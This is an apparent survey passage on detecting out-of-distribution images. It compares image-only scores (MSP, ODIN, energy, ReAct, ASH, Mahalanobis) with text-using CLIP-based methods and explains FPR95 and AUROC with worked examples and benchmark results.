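# Detecting out-of-distribution images with visual information alone and with text labels

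## The task, the two kinds of method, and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning system covers. For images, the system is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The classes on the list are in-distribution (ID), and everything else is OOD. The detector decides whether to accept the classifier's answer or reject the image, often by passing it to a person. The usual motivating cases are those in which a wrong answer does damage, such as a self-driving car meeting an obstacle it has no class for or a diagnostic system receiving a scan of a disease outside its list.

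An ordinary classifier with three classes, dog, cat and car, has no way to decline when given a photograph of a wolf. It computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the three logits and divides each result by their total, so that they sum to one like probabilities. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead in the logits can become a large lead in the probabilities, and the classifier may well label the wolf a dog with 95% probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a predicted-class probability of 91%. They also found that, although any single probability is a poor guide to confidence, OOD images tend to receive lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified ID images, and detection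 relies on tendencies like this.

A detector consists of a score S(x), which is higher when image x looks more ID, and a threshold λ. It accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. If dogs, cats and cars mostly score above 0.8 and the wolf scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 rejects the wolf. Nearly all the research concerns the choice of S. The detector must also preserve the classifier's accuracy on dogs, cats and cars. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this requirement to distinguish the task from anomaly detection, which does not involve identifying which normal class an image belongs to.

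### What kind of difference counts

An image can differ from the training images in two ways. Yang and colleagues describe the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but the set of labels stays the same, as with a car in fog or a pencil sketch of a dog. Under semantic shift, P(Y) changes because new classes appear, such as the wolf, and P(X) changes too because the new classes bring new images.

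Mainstream OOD detection targets only semantic shift. The detector should reject the wolf and accept the sketched dog, which the classifier ought to handle. This is hard because the detector receives only the image, and both shifts alter the image. A score that measures how unusual a picture looks may reject the sketch and accept the wolf. Yang and colleagues mention exceptions in some medical and privacy-sensitive systems, where the user may want to reject any image that departs from the training data, even if only in style.

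Semantic shift also varies in degree. The 2025 survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* divides OOD images into far, near and fine-grained, according to how closely they resemble the ID set. For a dog, cat and car classifier, a photograph of a brick wall is far-OOD and a wolf is near-OOD. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) built a hard test from near-OOD pairs, with dog as a known class and wolf as an unknown one.

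### Labels as numbers and labels as words

Image-only methods use images and, at most, class labels as index numbers. During training, the classifier receives "class 1", "class 2" or "class 3" with each picture, usually as a one-hot vector, such as (1, 0, 0) for dog, (0, 1, 0) for cat and (0, 0, 1) for car. Any two of these vectors are √2 apart, so the labels put dog as far from cat as from car, and the network has to learn from the pictures how similar dogs and cats are. The format of many datasets encourages this treatment. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, note that the vast majority of datasets annotate images with a numeric id and keep the English names in a separate file, and that some released versions appear to lack that file.

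Text-using methods pass the class names, or other words, through a text encoder and compare the result with the image. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes an image-only score as S(x; Y, I), where Y is the set of known labels and I is an image encoder. It writes a text-using score as S(x; Y, I, T), where T is the text encoder.

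Changing the class names while leaving the images and index numbers alone shows whether a detector uses text. If we swap "dog" and "car", an image-only detector produces exactly the same scores as before, while a text-using detector that ties names to particular images or prompts compares the image with different words. Replacing "car" with "wolf" is a better test. The image-only score for the wolf photograph stays the same, but the text-using score probably rises sharply because the list now contains a word that fits.

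Text labels can help because an image can look like a known class but mean something else. The wolf shares its fur, muzzle and posture with many dogs, and a detector trained only to separate dogs from cats and cars doesn't have to learn the details that set wolves apart. But text also introduces a source of error. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that detectors that use text withstand common image noise but are highly sensitive to how the text is phrased.

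### How CLIP compares an image with a text

Most detectors that use text build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision-language model that Radford and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To make the dataset broad, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and included up to 20,000 pairs per query.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a piece of text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Both embeddings have the same number of entries, e.g., 512 in CLIP-B/16, and the model rescales each to a vector of length one. It then compares them by cosine similarity, which for such vectors is the sum of the products of matching entries. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

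Training uses batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch, the model computes the similarity of every image with every text, more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. The loss is lower when the true pairs have high similarity and the others have low similarity. For each image, a softmax over all the texts should give the matching text the highest probability, and for each text, a softmax over all the images should do the same for the matching image. Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, and found the matching task far more efficient. The model divides the similarities by a temperature τ before the softmax. It learns τ during training, starting from 0.07, with the scaling factor 1/τ capped at 100.

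Nothing in this procedure involves a fixed list of classes, so the user can supply one afterwards. This is zero-shot classification, and it takes four steps:

1. Put each class name into a template, or prompt, such as "A photo of a {label}."
2. Encode the prompts, which gives one text embedding tₖ per class.
3. Encode the image, which gives v, and compute its cosine similarity with each tₖ.
4. Divide the similarities by τ and apply the softmax: p(k | x) = exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ).

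The text embeddings replace the learned weights of an ordinary classifier, so adding a class takes only one more line of text. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, a well-known network that was trained on them. CLIP was weak on specialised material, including satellite images, German traffic signs and tumours in lymph nodes. Its accuracy also depended on the wording of the text. The template alone added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and bare class names caused trouble when a word had two senses. For example, "boxer" is a dog breed in one pet dataset, but a text encoder without context could equally take it for an athlete.

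Like ordinary classification, zero-shot classification has the defect that its probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the wolf photograph has similarity 0.26 with the dog prompt, 0.21 with the cat prompt and 0.16 with the car prompt. At temperature τ = 0.01, dog receives about 99%, but at τ = 1 the three classes receive about 35%, 33% and 32%. A detector built on CLIP needs a score, computed from these similarities, that separates wolves from dogs. The simplest proposal, maximum concept matching by Ming and colleagues, takes the largest softmax probability at a suitable temperature.

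A detector that uses only CLIP's image encoder and measures distances between image embeddings is a borderline case. Captions shaped those embeddings during training, and Yang and colleagues remark that the image space carries a good deal of information from language. But the detector uses no text at test time, and changing the class names doesn't change its scores, so it is an image-only method. A detector whose prompt is made of learned vectors that correspond to no dictionary word counts as text-using, because those vectors still go through the text encoder.

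If a CLIP detector that uses class names beats one built on a network trained only on ImageNet, the advantage could come from the names or from CLIP's 400 million image-text training pairs. To isolate the effect of the names, an experiment has to use the same image encoder for both detectors.

### From "unlike the training data" to "not on the user's list"

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Yang and colleagues narrowed this to the labels, defining out-of-distribution (OOD) examples as those that share no class with the training set. They also defined them as examples to which the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise.

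Neither of the older definitions suits CLIP. Its training data almost certainly contain wolves, and its zero-shot classifier can label a wolf correctly if "wolf" is among the options, so the photograph would hardly be OOD under those definitions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the task for CLIP as detecting "samples that do not belong to any ID class text provided by the user". This definition doesn't depend on the pretraining data. If the user types "dog, cat, car", the wolf photograph is OOD, but adding "wolf" to the list makes it ID without any change to the model.

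The new definition is practical because it describes what a classifier's user wants to find out. But it makes the test easier for a model that has already seen the supposed unknowns. Li and colleagues warn of this leakage, in which a method that supplies words for unknown things may be identifying familiar objects by name when it appears to be inferring that something is new.

Some recent work rejects the user's list as the boundary between ID and OOD. *OODBench* (2026) argues that large-scale training leaves this boundary ill-defined and makes category-based definitions inadequate for vision-language models. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define OOD separately for each model. They pair an image with the concept it shows, e.g., a wolf photograph with "a photo of a wolf", and call the concept OOD for a model if the cosine similarity does not exceed that model's threshold.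 To set the threshold, they take 2,000 reference images from four ordinary datasets, find each image's highest similarity to any of 553 concept phrases, and use the 1,901st smallest of these values, so roughly 5% of the reference images lie above it. Across 37 models, the share of image-concept pairs above the model's threshold ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full benchmark.

Those figures from Luo and colleagues measure whether an image and a phrase match strongly in absolute terms, whereas a zero-shot classifier only needs the right phrase to score higher than the alternatives. A model could fail their test on a concept and still pick it out of a short list. Their result does undercut the assumption that a big enough model recognises everything, but Miyai and colleagues' definition is still more useful for a system with a declared list of classes, and most detectors that use text adopt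 it.

### What each family has to be given

The main families differ in what the user must supply before the detector can score its first image. For the family in the last row below, the user supplies it while the detector runs.

| Family | ID images | Labels as numbers | Class names | Outlier images | Outlier words | Stream of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only, scores from a classifier's outputs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
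| Image-only, distances and densities | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No | No |
| Image-only, training with outliers | Yes | Usually | No | Yes | No | No |
| Text-using, class names alone | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text-using, with negative labels | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Text-using, prompts learned from examples | A few per class | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Text-using, adaptation during use | No | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |

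Outlier images are training images from outside the known classes. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) took theirs from large general collections and kept them separate from the OOD test images. Outlier words, or negative labels, are the text equivalent. The user need not write them by hand. One method selects them from a large word collection, and another asks a language model for categories that look like a known class. Some prompt-learning methods also make their own outlier images by cutting background regions from the ID images.

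The last group in the table covers methods that change while they run. AdaNeg keeps a memory bank of test images it has classified as OOD and uses them in later decisions, and *TTL* (2026) learns text at test time. An image's score can therefore depend on which images came before it, unlike in the other methods in the table.

Both surveys of CLIP-based detection sort the methods by such inputs, but they use different categories. Miyai and colleagues first group methods by how many ID images they use. Zero-shot methods use none, and few-shot methods use a handful, commonly 1 to 16 per class. The survey then groups methods by whether they need training and whether they use prompts for OOD concepts. A zero-shot method may still need training. CLIPN, which adds a second text encoder for negated descriptions, is trained on an additional dataset but counts as zero-shot because that dataset contains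 no images from the ID task.

Li and colleagues object that a scheme based on ID images ignores the text half of a vision-language model. They sort methods into four groups by whether OOD images are seen or unseen and whether OOD texts are known or unknown. "Seen" usually refers to substitute outliers, such as crops or mixtures of ID images, rather than the OOD test images. Maximum concept matching falls under unseen and unknown, and negative labels fall under unseen and known. The two surveys sometimes classify the same method differently. Miyai and colleagues list ZOC and EOE, which both generate names for possible unknowns, as training-free, while Li and colleagues list both as requiring training. ZOC does train a generator for its labels, so whether it is training-free depends on which components are counted.

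### FPR95 and AUROC

Papers mostly report two metrics. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. If the detector accepts 30 of 100 OOD images of wolves at that threshold, FPR95 is 30%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.6 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. Because AUROC covers all thresholds,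 including many that nobody would use, two detectors with equal AUROC can have quite different FPR95.

Papers use the name FPR95 for two different quantities. The definition above treats ID as the positive class, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. The two values can differ widely for the same detector, so they are not comparable in a table. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the sign of the score changes too.

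Computing FPR95 also requires some ID images, because the cut-off is the score that accepts 95% of them. A zero-shot method needs only the class names to score an image, but a user who wants 95% acceptance still has to collect sample images of dogs, cats and cars to set the cut-off.

Neither number measures how often an alarm is correct, which depends on how common OOD images are. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% rejects 5% of ID images and 70% of OOD images. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it rejects 495 ID images and 70 OOD images, so about 12% of its 565 alarms are correct. If 5,000 of the inputs are OOD, it rejects 250 ID images and 3,500 OOD images, and 93% of its alarms are correct.

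Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes have very different base rates, and they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the base rate into account. In the example, even a detector that caught all 100 OOD images at the same threshold would raise 595 alarms, 83% of them false. For half the alarms to be correct, the user would have to move the threshold until the detector accepted 99% of ID images, which leaves 99 false alarms, and the detector would still have to catch 99 of the 100 OOD images.

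## Image-only scores from a classifier's outputs

The detectors that need the least computation derive a score from numbers that an already trained classifier produces anyway. Researchers call such methods post hoc because they don't change the classifier's weights. Most add almost no computation to classifying an image.

### The largest probability

The oldest score of this kind is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. If fₖ(x) is the logit for class k, then

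S(x) = maxₖ p(k | x), where p(k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

MSP is motivated by how classifiers are trained. They usually minimize the loss −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class, which pushes the probability of that class toward one. New photographs of dogs resemble the training dogs, so they tend to receive high probabilities too. Wolves and brick walls are not in the training data, so giving them a high probability never lowers the loss.

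Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. MSP reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against random noise. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 91% and 88%. Their digit classifier gave noise high probabilities, but MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because real digits mostly scored even higher. MSP can therefore work when probabilities are badly inflated, as long as those for ID images are higher than those for OOD images.

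The inflation comes from the network's geometry as well as from the exponential in the softmax. Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a single affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) within each. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that if we multiply an input x by an ever larger factor t, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the logits equal t·Vx + a for a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to t, and the largest probability approaches 100% unless two classes tie for the largest entry of Vx. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence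 predictions far away from the training data*, showed that these networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data.

Pixel values have a maximum, so no real image can lie arbitrarily far along such a path. The result shows that the architecture doesn't inherently lower confidence as inputs move away from the training images. It doesn't explain the confidence on the wolf, which lies close to the training images and gets a high dog probability because its features resemble a dog's.

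### Temperature and a nudge to the pixels

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN still uses the softmax to score an image, but first alters the image slightly and divides the logits by a large temperature T, often 1,000.

The temperature corrects a bias against ID images that resemble more than one class. In an invented example, a dog photograph has logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat and 0 for car, and an unfamiliar image has logits of 5, 1 and 1. MSP gives the dog photograph 0.88 and the unfamiliar image 0.96, which is the wrong order, because the dog photograph loses probability to cat. At T = 1,000, the dog photograph scores higher, with 0.33444 against 0.33422.

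Liang and colleagues explained this with a Taylor expansion. For large T, the score depends on U₁ − U₂/(2T), where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others and U₂ is the average squared gap. ID images tend to have a larger U₁, which raises the score. At equal U₁, their remaining logits also tend to be more unequal, which increases U₂ and lowers the score. A dog image gets a higher logit for cat than for truck, whereas an unfamiliar image often has one high logit and roughly equal values for the rest. Raising T shrinks the U₂ term until the ranking depends almost entirely on U₁. In the example, U₁ is 5 for the dog and 4 for the other image, so the dog scores higher when T is large enough.

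The change to the image exploits a difference in sensitivity. ODIN computes the gradient of the log-score with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise the score, and then shifts all of them by a tiny amount ε in that direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

To a first approximation, the perturbation raises the log-score by ε times the summed absolute gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so their scores tend to rise more than those of OOD images. The procedure is the reverse of an adversarial attack, which changes pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. The perturbation makes ODIN slower than MSP because each image needs a backward pass and a second forward pass.

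With a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. But Liang and colleagues had tuned T and ε on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, and a user facing unknown inputs would not have such images. They reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning appeared not to matter. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nevertheless criticizes the reliance on OOD data, since the original procedure yields a separate ε for each test dataset, and proposes a way to choose ε without such data.

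### Keeping the size of the logits

The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, and temperature scaling does not recover it. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by a common factor, which cancels in the softmax. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (5, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 5) have the same differences, so they get the same MSP score, with or without temperature scaling.

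One remedy is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit as the score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* to address a problem with large label sets. Many ImageNet classes look alike, so a classifier may split the probability for a clear photograph of a husky between two similar breeds. MSP then rejects the photograph as unfamiliar, although the only doubt is which breed it shows. The maximum logit stays high because a high logit for one breed doesn't lower the logit for the other.

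As this account predicts, the benefit was larger on two datasets with hundreds of classes than on CIFAR-10, which has ten, but it did not rise steadily with the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With a ResNet-50, it rose from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 types of scene. About half of the Places365 gain came from a test set of computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types outside the 365, the most realistic unknown images tested, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

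The energy score uses all the logits and keeps their size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrowed the name from physics, where states of low energy are the likely ones. They defined the energy of an image as

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

and used −E(x) as the score, so that ID images score higher. At T = 1, which worked best, the score is simply the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The formula behaves like a soft maximum. It is never below the largest logit, and with K classes it exceeds it by at most log K.

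| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 5 | 5.01 |
| (10, 5, 5) | 0.987 | 10 | 10.01 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.500 | 10 | 10.69 |

In the first two rows, MSP is the same but the energy score doubles, because the softmax discards information that the energy score keeps. Liu and colleagues showed that, in general, the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful signal. In the last row, two classes fit equally well, so MSP drops to a half, while the energy score rises slightly because it includes the evidence for both.

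Liu and colleagues argued that the size of the logits is informative because training raises the logit of the correct class on ID images, and with it the energy score. This argument is incomplete because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not require ID images to have large logits overall. They often do, but this is an empirical regularity that could hold for one network and fail for another.

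In the original experiments, energy separated OOD from ID images somewhat better than MSP did. Liu and colleagues gave the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier shown a house-number image. The image had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11, compared with 1.00 and 11.19 for a genuine CIFAR-10 image. Over six OOD datasets, energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two datasets, Textures and the house numbers. Most of the improvement was near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and the overall ordering of images changed little.

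### Editing the activations

The next group of methods changes the features that a classifier uses to compute its logits. The classifier's last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, turns the image into a feature vector h, whose entries are called activations. In a ResNet-50, h has 2,048 entries. The output layer computes the logits as Wᵀh + b, where the weight matrix W and the vector b are learned. ReAct and ASH modify h, pass it through the same output layer, and usually compute the energy score from the resulting logits.

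ReAct (for "rectified activations") caps every activation at a constant c, so each entry hᵢ becomes min(hᵢ, c). With c = 1, the activations (0.4, 0.7, 3.5) become (0.4, 0.7, 1). Sun, Guo and Li (2021) set c to the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data. They chose that percentile using images of random noise as stand-in outliers. When they set c at the 65th percentile, FPR95 was worse than with no capping, so a cap that is too low hurts detection.

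The cap removes a lot of activation from an OOD image but little from a typical ID image, because the OOD image's activations are more uneven. Sun and colleagues plotted the average activation of each unit in a ResNet-50. The averages were nearly constant across units on ImageNet, but varied widely on OOD datasets, with a few sharp peaks that inflate the energy score through the logits. They confirmed the reasoning in a mathematical model, in which the average reduction grows with both the spread of the activations and their skew towards high values.

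Sun and colleagues traced the peaks partly to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit using the mean and variance of the training data. Those statistics don't fit OOD images and can produce unusually large values. When they recomputed the statistics on a batch of OOD images, the peaks disappeared, and AUROC on species photographs from iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. A working detector can't do this, because it requires knowing in advance which images are OOD. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation showed similar irregularities and also benefited from clipping, so batch normalisation is not the whole cause.

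ASH, or activation shaping, makes a more drastic edit and needs no statistics from the training data. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, described it in two steps:

1. Find the p-th percentile of the image's own activations and set everything below it to zero. With p = 90, only the top tenth survives.
2. Adjust the survivors. ASH-P leaves them alone. ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the total equals the total before pruning. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the activations before pruning and s₂ the sum after it.

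Rescaling accounts for much more of the gain than pruning. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the average FPR95 was 58.4% for the energy score alone, 50.3% for ASH-P, and about 23% for both ASH-B and ASH-S. The peaks that Sun and colleagues observed may explain why rescaling helps. For example, the activations (2, 2, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5) both add up to 6, and ASH-S keeps the top two entries of each. For the even vector, s₁/s₂ is 6/4, so the multiplier is about 4.5 and the new total is 17.9. For the peaked vector, the ratio is 6/5, so the multiplier is about 3.3 and the new total is 16.6. If OOD images have more peaked activations, ASH-S therefore boosts them less. This explanation is an inference from the formula and the ReAct measurements; Djurisic and colleagues motivated ASH more generally, by the idea that the features of large networks contain far more than the task requires.

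*DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a related method, describes two others, both of which use the energy score. DICE keeps only the most informative weights of the output layer, and SCALE rescales the penultimate-layer activations.

The table shows the original results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over four OOD datasets: iNaturalist, Textures and two scene datasets. Djurisic and colleagues took the numbers for the older scores from Sun and colleagues.

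| Score | Change from plain MSP | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| ODIN | High temperature, altered pixels | 56.5% | 85.4% |
| Energy | Keeps the size of the logits | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| ReAct with energy | Also caps large activations | 31.4% | 93.0% |
| ASH-S with energy | Also prunes and rescales activations | 22.8% | 95.1% |

Capping reduced ImageNet accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but users can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the uncapped activations. The improvements were more modest on MobileNet, a smaller network, where energy had an FPR95 of 62.4%, ReAct 45.0% and ASH-S 38.7%.

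### How the scores rank on newer networks

This steady progress was shown on a few convolutional networks and has not carried over well to other networks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides a shared test platform that covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and adds a setting in which the detector must also accept images of known classes under covariate shift. The older scores are still standard baselines there. *TriScore* (2026) uses the platform to compare its new detector with 15 others, including MSP, maximum logit, ODIN, energy, ReAct and ASH, on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

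The strongest recent competitors measure distances between feature vectors. Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet models in *Mahalanobis++* and found that a distance score on features rescaled to length one beat other recent detectors. An earlier version of that distance ranked last in the ResNet-50 comparison by Sun and colleagues, with an FPR95 of 87.4%, so the ranking depends heavily on the network and on details of the score.

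*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports the most detailed results on output-based scores. It takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set, so they come from the same collection as the ID images, and runs 21 post hoc detectors on eight classifiers. Six are fine-tuned networks, and the other two are frozen networks with a simple output layer on top. The ranges below span the lowest to highest values across the eight classifiers.

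| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.5–85.8% | 71.7–75.7% |
| Energy | 67.2–88.9% | 68.9–79.2% |
| Energy with ReAct | 66.7–96.9% | 54.5–79.3% |
| ASH-S | 86.4–96.3% | 47.6–70.4% |

Every detector does poorly on this benchmark, where no combination of model and score has an FPR95 below 64.4%. ASH-S was the best score in the 2022 comparison, but here its AUROC is lower than plain energy's on all eight classifiers, and on four of them its FPR95 is above the 95% expected from random guessing. ReAct changes energy's AUROC by about two points or less on seven classifiers and lowers it from 71.5% to 54.5% on the eighth. Energy beats MSP on seven of the eight classifiers by FPR95 but on only three by AUROC. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called MSP a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass", and these results support that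 five years later. Scores from the Mahalanobis family, which measure distance to the class averages, are the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every classifier.

A plausible reason for the reversal is that ReAct and ASH depend on the distribution of activations in the networks they were designed for. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so a large value means strong evidence and the sums in ASH-S make sense. The final features of a vision transformer usually don't come out of a ReLU, and many of them are negative. Feature length is also an unreliable signal. Müller and Hein dispute the earlier claim that OOD images typically have shorter feature vectors than ID images, and attribute it mostly to results from simple networks. If ID images don't have longer feature vectors in a given model, scores that rely on the size of the logits are less justified. The ranking on ResNet-50 may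 therefore not hold for a new backbone, so a user has to test the scores again, including MSP.

### What the output layer leaves out

All these scores are limited by the output layer, which reduces the feature vector to one number per class. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. With three classes, the number is at least 2,045. Two images whose features differ only along these directions get exactly the same MSP, maximum logit and energy score, however different they look, and no other formula applied to the logits could separate them. ReAct and ASH recover a little of this information because they edit the features before the reduction, and a method called ViM uses the discarded part of the feature vector directly.

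The restriction begins before the output layer, since training also shapes the features. In a classifier for dogs, cats and cars, the features that distinguish wolves from dogs, such as longer legs and a narrower chest, lower the training loss only if they also help identify cats or cars. The network may still learn some of them by accident, and training on a larger label set with many dog breeds encourages it to learn finer detail. But if the features do not distinguish the wolf from a dog, its logits look like a dog's, and neither temperature scaling nor log-sum-exp can recover the missing information.

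An experiment by Liang and colleagues comes close to testing this. They split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 training classes and 20 unknown classes, so both groups had the same style and source. With a DenseNet, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1% on the 20 unknown classes and from 72.9% to 22.7% on TinyImageNet crops. ODIN therefore detected images from another dataset far better than it detected new classes from the same dataset. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports the same pattern on a larger scale, with high error rates for every score when the OOD images come from ImageNet itself. *BootOOD* (2025) concludes from several large benchmarks that post hoc methods often plateau when OOD images are close in meaning to the known classes, and that many scores are sensitive to the features they are computed from.

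## Image-only scores from distances and densities

A detector can avoid losing information in the output layer by working with the feature vector h directly. It records where the training images lie in feature space and gives a low score to any new image that lies elsewhere.

The methods differ mainly in how they describe the region that ID images occupy. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, k-nearest neighbours stores the training points, and ViM fits a linear subspace. Density models estimate how probable an image is, sometimes directly from its pixels.

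### The Mahalanobis score

The simplest distance score measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of dogs, cats and cars. But ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats all directions alike, even though features vary more in some directions than in others. A dog image may often deviate from the dog average by two units in a direction that reflects pose, but very rarely by that much in a direction in which dogs hardly differ.

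The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the spread of the training data in that direction. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced it to OOD detection in 2018. The version now in use, which Müller and Hein set out, takes only the penultimate-layer features and needs no tuning:

1. For each class k, average the feature vectors of its training images. This gives the class mean μₖ.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix C from all N differences: C = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_{yᵢ})(hᵢ − μ_{yᵢ})ᵀ, where yᵢ is the class of image i.
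3. For a new image with features h, compute the squared distance to each class mean: dₖ(x) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ).
4. Use the smallest distance, with a minus sign so that ID images score higher: S(x) = −minₖ dₖ(x).

Suppose the features have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, like many training points, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away. If the score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance, a threshold of −9 accepts (2, 0) and rejects (0, 2).

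The score implies a probability model in which each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share the covariance C. Under this model, the log-density of an image within class k is a constant minus dₖ/2, so the nearest class is also the one that gives the image the highest density. A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has more than half a million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from the approximately 1,300 training images in one ImageNet class. The shared matrix uses all 1.28 million images. The detector stores about a million numbers for the class means and another million for C⁻¹.

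A variant called relative Mahalanobis fits one more Gaussian to all the training images, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to this Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. Ren and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for near-OOD images, reasoning that comparing the fit of two models is more informative than using the fit of one.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others. Müller and Hein tested it on two vision transformers using NINCO, an OOD set cleaned of images that show ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, but the score had an FPR95 of 58.2% on it. A ViT-B/16 trained with the augreg recipe is less accurate, at 84.5%, but its FPR95 was only 31.3%.

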